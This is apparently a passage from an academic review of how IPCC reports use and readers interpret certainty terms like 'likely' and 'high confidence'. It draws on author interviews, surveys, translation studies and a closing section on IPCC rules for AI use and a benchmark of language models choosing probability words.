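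Authors who thought the paired ratings could be converted also differed on when to convert them. Some converted every clear case and kept the pairs for hard ones. In chapter 4 of the land report, most authors kept the pairs in the body of the chapter because they were more explicit, and converted them only for the summary. A finding rated "medium evidence, high agreement" may therefore be a hard case in one chapter and an ordinary one in another.

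Two interviewees rejected the idea of converting ratings of evidence and agreement into a level of confidence. To them, the ratings describe the literature, while a level of confidence commits the authors personally. One called it "upping the ante". An author who thinks this way might rate the evidence as robust and still hesitate to declare high confidence. Janzwood objects that the ratings already commit the authors, who have to decide what counts as enough research and as good research. Janzwood is right, but authors can still feel the difference and write accordingly.

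Habits from different fields probably enter most easily when authors judge what counts as enough evidence. Harris points out that authors must weigh several qualities of the evidence, with no rule for combining them. They might have plenty of good, independent data that conflict, or plenty of poor data that agree. Fields that weigh these qualities differently would all be following the note, and each would call its best evidence "robust".

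Agreement raises a further problem because it partly depends on the evidence. Wüthrich finds it odd that agreement could be low when evidence is robust, if scientists base their views on the evidence. Harris adds that high agreement on limited evidence should worry an assessor, yet it raises confidence on the grid. The philosophers William Rehg and Kent Staley note that IPCC authors mostly infer agreement from publications rather than polling scientists. Those publications are also the evidence, so the same papers can count twice.

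Harris concludes that only the evidence should determine confidence, and that expert disagreement should be reflected in the rating of that evidence. This may go too far, because researchers can share a large body of good data and still dispute what it means, and readers benefit from seeing that dispute separately. But Harris's objection explains why two careful teams could rate the evidence and agreement in the same literature differently, before they use the confidence scale.

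### How ratings get into a chapter

Authors would use terms somewhat inconsistently even with perfect rules. "Likely" is an ordinary English word, and people who often write about uncertainty use it without thinking. Chapter 5 of the land report states that large shifts in land use and crop choice "will likely be necessary to sustain production growth". The IPCC usually italicizes its defined terms, but "likely" is not italicized here and doesn't seem to be based on a probability. One author who was interviewed kept wanting to sum up a balance of evidence as "likely" or "unlikely", and had to write "it is expected that" instead. The IPCC doesn't define that phrase, so using it avoided misusing a defined term but made the statement vaguer.

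Authors also have to decide which sentences need a rating. One author asked where "established fact" ends and "very high confidence" begins. Another contrasted global sea-level rise, where a rating is essential, with particular ecosystems, where the answer is often "it depends". An ecologist who assesses many local cases may have to choose between a broad claim with many exceptions and a long list of narrow claims, a choice that hardly arises for a global average.

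Interviewees said it was common to merge several findings under one new rating, especially in summaries that draw on several chapters. One team took care to keep the merged claim traceable to its evidence. But if the original ratings came from chapters with different standards, the new rating mixes those standards.

Some teams wrote their sections first and added ratings later, once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. A coordinating lead author, the head of a chapter team, strongly encouraged one author to end every section with a rated sentence. Ratings chosen this way risk becoming labels for finished text, when the judgement of the evidence should have shaped it. Two chapters contained large tables that used colours and symbols for ratings, and one interviewee admitted that authors were mostly "winging it" with these.

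Interviewees blamed lack of time more than anything else. IPCC authors are volunteers with other jobs, so they draft and answer review comments on evenings and weekends, and special reports have shorter schedules than the main assessments. One interviewee said the latest special reports showed the guidelines "under pressure" rather than at their best. Authors heard presentations on the uncertainty language at each of their first three meetings, which experienced authors considered an improvement, but several wanted exercises with examples from their own chapters. Few people outside a chapter team checked its terms, because the co-chairs had too much other work and governments rarely debated a particular certainty term in their approval sessions.

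These accounts explain how inconsistency arises, but 14 interviews cannot show how much each cause contributes. Time pressure and poor checking would mostly add random differences between teams. Lasting differences between fields more likely come from shared habits, such as how much evidence a discipline expects or how its senior authors teach others to interpret the scales.

### A repair with nested probability ranges

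Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a precise rule for combining confidence and likelihood in 2018. They started from a puzzle in Working Group I's 2013 findings on equilibrium climate sensitivity:

- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be less than 1°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C (medium confidence).

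The evidence about moderate values was better than the evidence about extreme ones, which makes the different confidence levels seem reasonable. But "very unlikely above 6°C" is mathematically equivalent to "very likely 6°C or below", so the medium-confidence finding also covers the low and middle values, where Working Group I claimed high confidence.

If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most about a third is left for values above 6°C. This follows by arithmetic from a high-confidence finding, so it should have high confidence too. Working Group I then seems to have both high and medium confidence in its statements about warming above 6°C.

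Helgeson and his co-authors resolve the contradiction by attaching confidence to the whole claim, including its probability range, instead of to the outcome alone. Authors can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most a third. The second claim is safer because its range is wider. Authors can raise their confidence without new research by widening the range, or narrow the range by accepting less confidence.

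*Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision* (2017) works through an example that starts with a collection of probability distributions, each a curve that spreads 100% of the probability over the possible values of climate sensitivity. The paper sorts the curves by plausibility. The most plausible curves form the medium-confidence set, and adding the next most plausible gives the high-confidence set. To rate an outcome, the paper takes the lowest and highest probability that any curve in the chosen set gives it.

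In the example, the medium-confidence set contains two curves, and the high-confidence set contains those two plus three more. The curves are invented, but they roughly reproduce the IPCC's three findings.

| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence (two curves) | High confidence (five curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 0–10%, "very unlikely" | 0–20% |
| Below 1°C | 0–1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 0–5%, "extremely unlikely" |
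| 1.5 to 4.5°C | within the high-confidence range | just over 60% to nearly 100%, roughly "likely" |

The 20% comes from the invented curves. The published findings alone imply only the looser limit of about a third.

Under the model, a set of findings about one quantity is consistent if some nested family of curves could produce all of them. Suppose a team reported with high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C was 0–5%, and with medium confidence that it was 0–10%. These findings are inconsistent because a curve that gives 10% would have to belong to the smaller, medium-confidence set but not to the larger, high-confidence set that contains it.

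Two fields may describe equal knowledge in different words because they weigh precision and safety differently. A team that values precision might publish "very unlikely, medium confidence", while a team that values safety might publish "unlikely, high confidence". Authors who publish only one of these make part of the choice for the reader. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill would like the IPCC to report at more than one level of confidence where that is informative. A reader with little at stake could then use the narrower range, and a reader facing a catastrophic loss could use the wider one.

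The proposal also uses confidence to convey how much research supports a finding, which a likelihood term alone cannot show. Working Group I's likely range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, the same as in 1990, 1995 and 2001, although the research behind it had grown greatly.

If one team has high confidence that low rainfall is likely, and another has high confidence that low temperatures are likely, the model requires high confidence that both statements are correct. Many people would want to lower their confidence as statements accumulate, since each could be wrong. But the model does not make the combination of low rainfall and low temperatures likely. If each has a probability of at least 66%, the probability of both could be as low as 32%.

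The proposal also changes the order of work. Under the 2010 guidance, a team decides its level of confidence before it considers likelihood. In the nested model it cannot, because its confidence depends on how wide a probability range it wants to state.

The model corrects the logic connecting the two scales, but even if every team adopted it, two fields could still apply different standards for "high confidence". The 2017 paper acknowledges this and calls for a common scale, comparable to the standard metre in Paris, but does not supply one. The model is also of little use for findings without a probability, which are common in Working Groups II and III.

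### Could the IPCC build the nested sets?

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique by Harris, argues that the proposal fails even on its own terms. The argument depends on where the curves come from and what their probabilities mean.

Each curve could be a candidate for the true, objective chances, with confidence expressing how sure the authors are that the set contains the right curve. Harris accepts that this interpretation is coherent but denies that it suits climate science. The published curves for climate sensitivity are broad mainly because researchers lack knowledge about past climates, aerosols and feedbacks. They do not describe a physical process that gives a different sensitivity each time, like rolling a die.

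The curves could instead represent the degrees of belief that the authors consider reasonable in light of all the evidence. Harris finds this interpretation more plausible, but the authors would need a collection of curves that each combine all the evidence, and few such curves exist. Steven Sherwood and colleagues published one of the first for climate sensitivity in 2020, after decades of research on that single number. For quantities such as monsoon rainfall, authors have much less research to build on. They would also need a principled way to rank curves that all fit the evidence, and Harris knows of none.

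A team could avoid this work by ranking one curve from each published study, but the resulting ranges would not represent anyone's estimate. A study that uses only ice-age climates, or only recent warming, gives a probability based on part of the evidence, and no one who knows the rest should believe it. Harris suspects that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill had this approach in mind, since they cited published studies to justify the shape of their example curves.

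A simple case supports Harris. Suppose two independent lines of evidence each make a sensitivity below 2°C improbable. Together they make it even less probable, which is how Working Group I reasoned in the Sixth Assessment. But when the two curves are put into a set, the range can only stay the same or widen, never becoming narrower than either curve alone would allow. A team that collected curves from separate studies would look less certain as its evidence improved.

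Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that the criticism stems from two misunderstandings. They defend trading precision for confidence, and trace the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. Bayesianism here is the view that an assessor should combine all the evidence into one set of degrees of belief. They also deny ever having committed to a particular procedure for producing confidence judgements, and add that the Sixth Assessment used a version of the procedure that Harris considers unworkable.

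The reply weakens the claim that nobody could apply the model and protects the model from the objection to collecting curves from single studies. But if the proposal leaves the procedure open, hydrologists and economists could build their sets in different ways and give them the same label, which would make the label less consistent across fields. At present, the model looks more useful for finding contradictions between published statements than for choosing the ratings.

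### What kind of number is "likely"?

Both sides of this dispute assume that a likelihood should have a definite meaning as a probability. Dethier argues that the IPCC's likelihoods have no single such meaning, even within Working Group I, because its authors draw on two schools of statistics. Classical statistics uses confidence intervals, and if researchers calculated many 90% confidence intervals, about 90% of them would contain the true value. Bayesian statistics uses credible intervals, and a 90% credible interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and some prior assumptions. The 2013 finding on warming from greenhouse gases was based on classical statistics, while that year's finding on climate sensitivity was Bayesian.

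In the Sixth Assessment, Working Group I combined Bayesian and classical results in a single estimate of how much warming people had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17°C, a classical study gave 0.92 to 1.30°C, and a third study gave 0.94 to 1.22°C. The group took the narrowest range, to a tenth of a degree, that covered all three, and called that range, 0.8 to 1.3°C, "likely". Because the range was chosen this way, "likely" here is neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief.

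Dethier therefore proposes a "thin" reading, in which a likelihood term indicates how compatible a finding is with the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to whichever method the authors judged best. If they lowered the term to allow for a missing source of error, that correction is part of the method. This reading fits Working Group I's practice better than the alternatives do, and it lets authors compare studies without first settling a philosophical argument. It also weakens Harris's complaint about ranges with no coherent interpretation, since the IPCC already publishes ranges that mix different kinds of probability.

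But the thin reading makes "likely" less informative than its definition suggests. Two chapters can both use the term for 66 to 100% when one score comes from a classical test and the other from an expert survey, but their findings won't necessarily prove right equally often. Dethier also warns against using such scores directly to calculate which policy has the best expected outcome. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill designed their nested ranges for roughly that kind of calculation, so they need the probabilities to mean more than Dethier thinks the IPCC's present methods can justify.

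## Do experts and readers attach the same probability to the same term?

Janzwood's 14 interviews showed that IPCC authors interpret the certainty scales differently, but could not measure how large the differences are. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed a larger group of IPCC contributors about which probabilities they had in mind when they read "likely" or "very unlikely". Psychologists have asked the public similar questions. Neither group's answers closely match the official definitions, and the public's answers are much further from them.

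### How IPCC contributors read the terms

Kause and colleagues recruited in two rounds in 2018. In April and May, a team member who was also an author of the special report on land emailed its other contributors. In October, the team wrote to contributors to the Sixth Assessment Report and the special reports of the same cycle, using contact details from the IPCC's website. In all, 346 people opened the survey. They could skip any question, and 47% did not name a discipline. Earth sciences was the most common answer (74 people), followed by social sciences (62), physical sciences (49), engineering (33) and life sciences (32). Some named more than one.

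The experts rated how familiar, clear and useful they found the 2010 guidance note on confidence levels, and how often they followed it. They chose a level of confidence for seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. Then they assigned probabilities to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with "high confidence" and with "medium confidence". For every pair they gave a range and a best estimate, once for the terms alone and once for the terms in a sentence from an IPCC report, such as the finding that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, is very unlikely to collapse this century.

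Kause and colleagues counted a range as accurate if it fell inside the official one, which is 66–100% for "likely" and 0–10% for "very unlikely". For "likely, high confidence", 50% of the ranges passed. For "likely, medium confidence", only 18% did. The figures for "very unlikely" were 42% with high confidence and 20% with medium confidence. The test is strict, since someone who answers "60 to 90%" for "likely" fails it just as someone who answers "20 to 40%" does. So the 50% does not mean that half the experts misunderstood the term. (The definitions are easy to mix up, though. Kause and colleagues themselves at one point give the range for "very likely" as 66–100%.)

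The fall from 50 to 18% is more revealing, because the official range for "likely" is the same at every level of confidence. When the experts saw "medium confidence", they moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% and made the ranges about three points wider. They treated doubt about the evidence as a reason to lower the probability, as authors do on the substitutional reading. Most of Janzwood's interviewees leaned towards the other reading, on which the range for "likely" should not have changed. The wording of the survey may have contributed, since the experts had to give one "numerical likelihood" for a finding that carried both terms. But readers of an IPCC report see the same two terms with even less guidance.

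The experts' ranges for "medium confidence" were wider yet less often accurate. Kause and colleagues see a conflict with the nested model of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in which wider ranges are held with more confidence. I don't think this counts against the model, because there a wider range is more likely to contain the true value, whereas the survey scored whether the expert's range fitted inside the official one, which is less likely for a wide range.

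Kause and colleagues contradict themselves on whether context widened the ranges. They write in the abstract that the ranges were wider when the terms appeared in IPCC sentences, but in the results section the average width was 21.4 percentage points for the bare terms and 19.4 for the terms in sentences. Their statistical model gives a similar reduction of 2.0 points, so the abstract seems to have the direction backwards. They also mention that the medians looked slightly different from what the model indicated. Either way, two points is a small effect on a width of about 20.

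When choosing confidence levels, the experts gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement, and agreement mattered more when the evidence was robust. The guidance note tells authors to report only the evidence and agreement ratings, without a confidence level, when there is little evidence and low agreement, but 88% of the experts chose a level in that case.

### Differences between disciplines

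| Discipline | People answering | Familiar or very familiar with the note | Follow it always or very frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 16 | 87% | 81% |
| Earth sciences | 45 | 73% | 69% |
| Life sciences | 29 | 66% | 52% |
| Social sciences | 49–52 | 64% | 53% |
| Engineering | 26–28 | 64% | 50% |

Physical scientists knew the note best and said they followed it most, but their percentages are based on only 16 people, so if two had answered differently, a percentage would have changed by about 12 points. Most of the 49 people who ticked physical sciences had presumably ticked another discipline too, and Kause and colleagues seem to have counted them elsewhere. The gap in use of the note between earth scientists and the three groups below them is based on more answers. Scientists in all the disciplines rated the note about equally clear and useful.

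Earth scientists gave accurate ranges more often than social scientists, though the confidence interval for the difference only just excludes zero. Experts who named several disciplines did better than those who named one. Of the 111 experts with one discipline, 29% got none of the eight ranges right, compared with 8% of the 39 with several. Even among those with several disciplines, only 8% got all eight right. The survey cannot separate the effect of discipline from that of experience with IPCC reports, and people who work across fields may have had more practice with the scales.

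Kause and colleagues also found that experts' confidence rose slightly more steeply with the evidence among life scientists and engineers than among earth scientists, but for life scientists the interval includes no difference. This is the only survey of its kind here, and half of its sample left the discipline question blank. It supports the claim that fields differ in how well they know the official definitions, but it is much weaker evidence that each field has its own stable meaning for "likely".

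Some contributors objected to the scales themselves. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" Another, writing about human behaviour and values, complained of being "shoehorned" into the confidence language. Someone who thinks a term does not suit the subject has little reason to memorise its probability range.

### What lay readers make of the same words

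Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to show the probability they thought the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values consistent with it. Some saw only the sentences. Others could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time with one click. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside every term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one inside it.

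Only 6% of the ranges that readers gave for the four main terms lay wholly inside the official ranges when they didn't have the table, compared with 14% when they did. With the table, 16% of readers gave an accurate range for "likely" and 8% for "very unlikely". On a similar test by Kause and colleagues, 50% of experts gave an accurate range for "likely" and 42% for "very unlikely" when the terms were paired with "high confidence". When "likely" was paired with "medium confidence" instead, the experts did hardly better than the readers.

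The volunteers' estimates were too close to 50%. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%, although it officially starts at 90%. For the negative terms, the wording of the sentences may explain part of the error. Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to balance the set, so readers had to judge, for example, how probable it was that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent. Anyone who missed the "not" would have given a very high number.

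But readers tend to interpret these terms as closer to 50% than intended. This tendency and the wide variation between individual readers are the best replicated results in the field. In 2014, Budescu and three co-authors published a survey with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the total at almost 11,000 valid responses. Each person read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". In all 25 samples, people took the statements to be less extreme than the authors intended. According to Fordham University, Budescu's employer, the vast majority read "very likely" as a probability of around 70%.

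It is less clear who misreads the terms most. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between how people read the terms and their age, sex or attitudes to climate change. But a later study by the same group found that interpretations varied with ideology and views on the environment.

### With the number beside the word

Half of the 2014 sample saw the sentences together with the IPCC's table, and the other half saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below shows the share of estimates that matched the official definitions, next to the median estimates from 2009. In both studies, "word alone" includes readers who had the IPCC's definitions in a separate table.

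| Term | Median 2009, word alone | Median 2009, with range | Matching 2014, word alone | Matching 2014, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (90–100%) | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely (66–100%) | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely (0–33%) | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely (0–10%) | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

In 2009, readers who saw only the words gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median, 33%. Readers who also saw numbers distinguished the two terms and gave narrower ranges for all four. Adding the numbers also cut the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put at least two terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. In 2014, the numbers raised the match rate, averaged over the four terms, from 27% to 40%. The rate roughly doubled for the two extreme terms and rose less for the moderate ones. The numbers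 helped in every sample, and readers of different languages also agreed more with one another.

Even so, 60% of readers still gave a wrong answer with the right one in front of them. In an interview with Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net, Budescu suggested that some people could not set aside their own view of the event's probability, though the instructions asked only what the authors meant. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent may read "greater than 90%" and still enter 75. If so, part of the error comes from readers' own beliefs about the event, and defining the terms will not remove it.

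The format may matter too. In their systematic review, *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings*, Kause, Bruin and colleagues (2021) conclude that people understand ranges better when they see both a lower and an upper bound. "Greater than 90%" gives only the lower bound. Understanding was also better among people with stronger numerical skills and among those with stronger beliefs about climate change, which fits Budescu's explanation.

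None of these experiments tested the government delegates who approve the summaries. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for the Fifth Assessment, told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms, since none "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections doesn't show that they understood the terms as intended, because a delegate who takes "very likely" to mean 75% has no reason to object.

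### Frequency, severity and language

Psychologists have known for decades that people interpret the same term differently depending on the event it describes. *Lost in translation* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) cites several experiments on how the event's frequency affects interpretation. (This is the psychologist Adam Harris, not the Harris who wrote the thesis on the IPCC's framework.) People start from a rough idea of how often such events happen, and this influences the probability they attach to the term. They take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in a monsoon than for rain in a desert, although the forecaster may have meant the same probability both times.

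In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people assign a higher probability to a term when it refers to a very bad outcome than when it refers to a more neutral one, as other psychologists had reported in 1990. One possible reason is that underestimating the chance of a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. Several teams have replicated the effects of both severity and rarity, but the two are hard to combine into a prediction because catastrophes tend to be rare, and rarity should lower the probability readers assign while severity should raise it.

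These effects could make a term inconsistent between fields even if every author used it correctly. Working Group II writes about failed harvests and flooded towns, while Working Group I writes more often about temperatures and ocean currents. Readers might assign a higher probability to "unlikely" when it describes a famine than when it describes a shift in a wind pattern. It is unclear whether this happens with IPCC text. The 13 sentences in the 2009 experiment all concerned the physical climate, and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term. They did notice that readers gave "likely" higher probabilities for a vague event (the "most extreme" hot and cold nights) than for a precise one (a four-metre rise in sea level).

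The clearest comparison between languages comes from the *Lost in translation* experiments. Harris and colleagues asked 110 first-year psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, in eastern China, for the number that best matched each of the IPCC's seven main terms. The students saw no climate sentences and no table. The Chinese terms came from the IPCC's own translation of its 2007 report, which mistakenly translated "unlikely" as a word that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave that word a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation for the main comparison.

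The Chinese medians were 86.5% for "virtually certain", 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely". On average, Chinese answers were 20 points from the middle of the scale and British answers were 32. Only 37% of the British students and 6% of the Chinese students put all seven terms in the official order. Harris and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in London's Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan. The Chinese medians for "very likely" and "likely" were again 70% and 50%, so to them "likely" meant no more than "about as likely as not". The British did worse on "very unlikely" than in the first study. Someone in the park was overheard reasoning that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

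Chinese speakers therefore gave the translation of "likely" a low probability in two quite different samples. The cause is uncertain, because the design cannot separate a poor translation from a difference in how Chinese speakers talk about probability. Both samples also came from one city in each country, and the people in the Chinese park were older and better educated than those in London.

Two terms can also convey similar probabilities and still leave readers with different ideas about the science. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" to mean 19%. When a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with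 colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist spoke of "a small possibility". The effect was weaker when the projected change exceeded what people expected. This is awkward for the IPCC, which rates agreement on a separate scale, because readers may infer disagreement from a term that only states a probability.

### A scale built from ordinary usage

If readers keep interpreting "very likely" as a lower probability than the IPCC intends, closer to 70%, the IPCC could change the definition to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) worked out a scale based on readers' interpretations in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They used American answers from the part of the multi-country survey that asked for a lowest, highest and best value for each term outside any sentence, with 331 to 352 answers per term.

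Ho and colleagues' simpler method uses only the best values. It plots how often people chose each number for "unlikely" and for "very unlikely", and puts the boundary between the terms where the two curves cross. Their other method uses all three values to estimate how well each probability from 0 to 100% fits a term, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). They averaged these "membership functions" over all respondents and assigned each probability to the term it fitted best.

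| Term | IPCC | From best values | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked the scales against British and Australian respondents' answers to the IPCC sentences. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones matched the IPCC's ranges, even though the respondents had the IPCC's table. The scale based on best values matched 44% of the British estimates and 41% of the Australian ones, and the scale based on membership functions matched 50% and 45%.

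Some of that gain is automatic, since a range of 25 points for "very likely" is easier to hit than one of 10. But an author could no longer use "very likely" to distinguish a probability of 92% from one of 77%, and a 42% chance would count as "likely" even though the event would probably not happen. The second problem arises partly because the scale has only four terms, with none for the middle. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on how many terms a scale has.

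They repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts, deriving scales from 34 Canadians and testing them on 27 Britons. The membership scale matched 79% of the British judgements, compared with 56% for the official British scale and 53% for the American one. The scale from the simpler method matched only 58%, so the advantage depended heavily on the method. Both samples were small. The official British and American scales differ on every term. For example, "very likely" means 80–95% in the American scale and 75–85% in the British one. For most terms, the British analysts' own usage was closer to the American definitions.

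Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no universal scale and recommend a separate one for each application. They give the example of a drug regulator, whose readers may interpret "unlikely" differently when it describes a side effect of a common painkiller than when it describes a side effect of an experimental treatment for a deadly disease. If the IPCC used separate scales within a single report, it would lose the common definitions that let readers compare chapters.

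## What happens when a language model applies or rewrites an assessment's terms?

IPCC authors and readers both depart from the official definitions of certainty terms. Language models add more steps at which a term can change or disappear. A model may find or translate the papers that authors rate, or summarize the finished report for someone who won't read it.

### From the literature search to the chatbot

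In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) divide the possible uses of AI in an IPCC report into finding the literature, assessing it and communicating the results. Authors most obviously need help with finding the literature. According to the IPCC workshop paper of February 2026, the literature on climate change doubles every five to six years, and about as many studies now appear each year as the first four assessments covered in total.

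The workshop paper suggests tasks for several kinds of software. Classifiers, which assign texts to categories, could filter more than 50,000 records for relevance or sort review comments. Embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that a computer can measure their similarity, could find related papers in other languages. Large language models could summarise tables and translate abstracts. Systems that run their own searches could map where papers contradict each other and record the source of each claim.

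Authors working on the special report on cities may do only some of this. They may not use AI to write assessment text, draw conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. A seven-page table classifies common uses as permitted, permitted with caution or prohibited. Every chapter team must declare its use of AI on a form, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism. The UN Environment Programme set similar rules for its latest Global Environment Outlook. It barred AI-generated text from the manuscripts and required experts to get its approval before using a generative tool for anything else.

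Each set of rules covers a single report. A comprehensive AI policy for the whole IPCC would need the consensus of member governments, which Buck and colleagues think could be hard to get. The IPCC (2026) announced that recommendations from the February workshop would guide the next assessment's authors. But the workshop paper left open whether standards should bind the whole IPCC, bind one working group, or be left to each author team. If working groups adopt different AI standards, they will repeat what happened before 2010, when they used the certainty terms differently.

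AI can affect the ratings even when it doesn't assign them, through earlier tasks it is permitted to do, such as literature search and translation. Authors judge agreement from the papers they have seen. If a search tool misses studies in languages other than English, or favours research from rich countries, the literature may look more unanimous than it is. The workshop paper warns of both biases. They would probably distort ratings of local impacts and adaptation more than ratings in atmospheric physics, since evidence about a particular town or crop is more likely to appear in regional journals and government reports. Translation can also introduce errors. The IPCC's own Chinese translation once turned "unlikely" into "impossible", and an author who reads only a machine translation of an abstract would not notice a similar mistake.

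The workshop paper reserves the ratings for people partly because they require expert knowledge that may not have been published yet, and an understanding of mechanisms and of the quality of the evidence. It also says that general-purpose models tend to be overconfident and that specialised ones struggle with the reasoning behind a confidence level. It attributes such limits to the systems' architecture and does not expect gradual improvement to remove them. That goes beyond the evidence, which comes largely from models that newer ones have replaced. The paper, which the IPCC has not endorsed, also lists "confidence calibration" as a possible task for small specialised models. A better argument for the rule is that authors are responsible for every sentence in their chapter, including its rating, however capable models become.

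### Choosing a word for a known probability

The simplest way for a model to apply the IPCC's vocabulary is to turn a number into a word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. The researchers generated artificial predictions, each consisting of 100 numbers such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, to imitate a forecasting system's repeated estimates of one probability. They varied the most probable value from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points and used ten settings for how tightly the estimates clustered around it, which made 100 combinations.

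The language model read the numbers and picked one term for the likelihood of the event and one for the uncertainty of the prediction. The likelihood terms were the IPCC's seven main ones, but the prompt did not give their official ranges. The seven uncertainty terms, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", are not from any IPCC scale.

Each question paired a number with one of six stories: a catastrophic flood, a patient's possible cancer, a dangerous reaction to a drug, a bet, a restaurant recommendation, or the chance of seeing the northern lights. A model that uses terms consistently should choose the same word for 75% in all six. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked every question ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

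They call their main measure "calibration", but it scores whether the model's words are in the right order and doesn't compare them with outcomes. The score is based on every pair of predictions to which the model gave different words. It is the fraction of those pairs in which the stronger word went with the higher probability, with ties counting half. Suppose a model calls predictions of 15% and 35% "unlikely" and predictions of 25% and 75% "likely". Of the four pairs, only 35% and 25% are in the wrong order, so the score is 0.75.

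Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then lower the score if the model left some of the seven words unused. They multiply it by the logarithm of the number of words used, divided by the logarithm of seven. This factor is 0.36 for two words, 0.83 for five and 0.92 for six, so the model in the example ends up with a score of 0.27. A separate consistency score is the share of pairs of repeated answers that match.

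| Model | Order, likelihood | Order, uncertainty | Consistency, likelihood | Consistency, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
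| Gemma3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, used the same likelihood word for a given probability across very different subjects, and across temperature settings and repetitions. Most smaller models' scores changed with the subject, but in no common direction, and higher stakes did not make the models systematically better or worse. People who read the IPCC's terms are less consistent than GPT-5.4 was, because they attach a higher probability to a word when the event is common or disastrous. The comparison is loose, since those people turned words into numbers and the models turned numbers into words.

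The scores in the middle of the table are worse than they look, because a model that picked among all seven words at random would put half its pairs in the right order by luck and score about 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.18, which is what a model would get by using two words in random order. Its consistency was still 0.96 because it nearly always repeated the same uninformative answer.

A model can score highly without following the IPCC's definitions. The probabilities in the test ran from 5 to 95%, so "virtually certain" (at least 99%) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1%) never applied. A model that followed the definitions would have used only five terms and scored at most 0.83. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.96, so in most runs it must have used at least one of the two extreme terms outside its official range. This isn't a fault, because the model was never given the ranges, but it would matter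 in a report. A planner who reads that a flood is "exceptionally unlikely" will assume a risk of at most 1%, when the forecast may have been 5%.

In the middle of the scale, GPT-5.4 came close to the official meanings. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared each chosen word with the midpoint of published ranges, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and the smaller models by 24 to 41. A model that followed the IPCC's table exactly would still be off by about 6 points on average. For example, a 75% chance is officially "likely", but the midpoint of "likely" is 83%. All nine models tended to choose words that overstated the probability, though GPT-5.4 did so by only one point on average.

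### Why did the models do worse on uncertainty?

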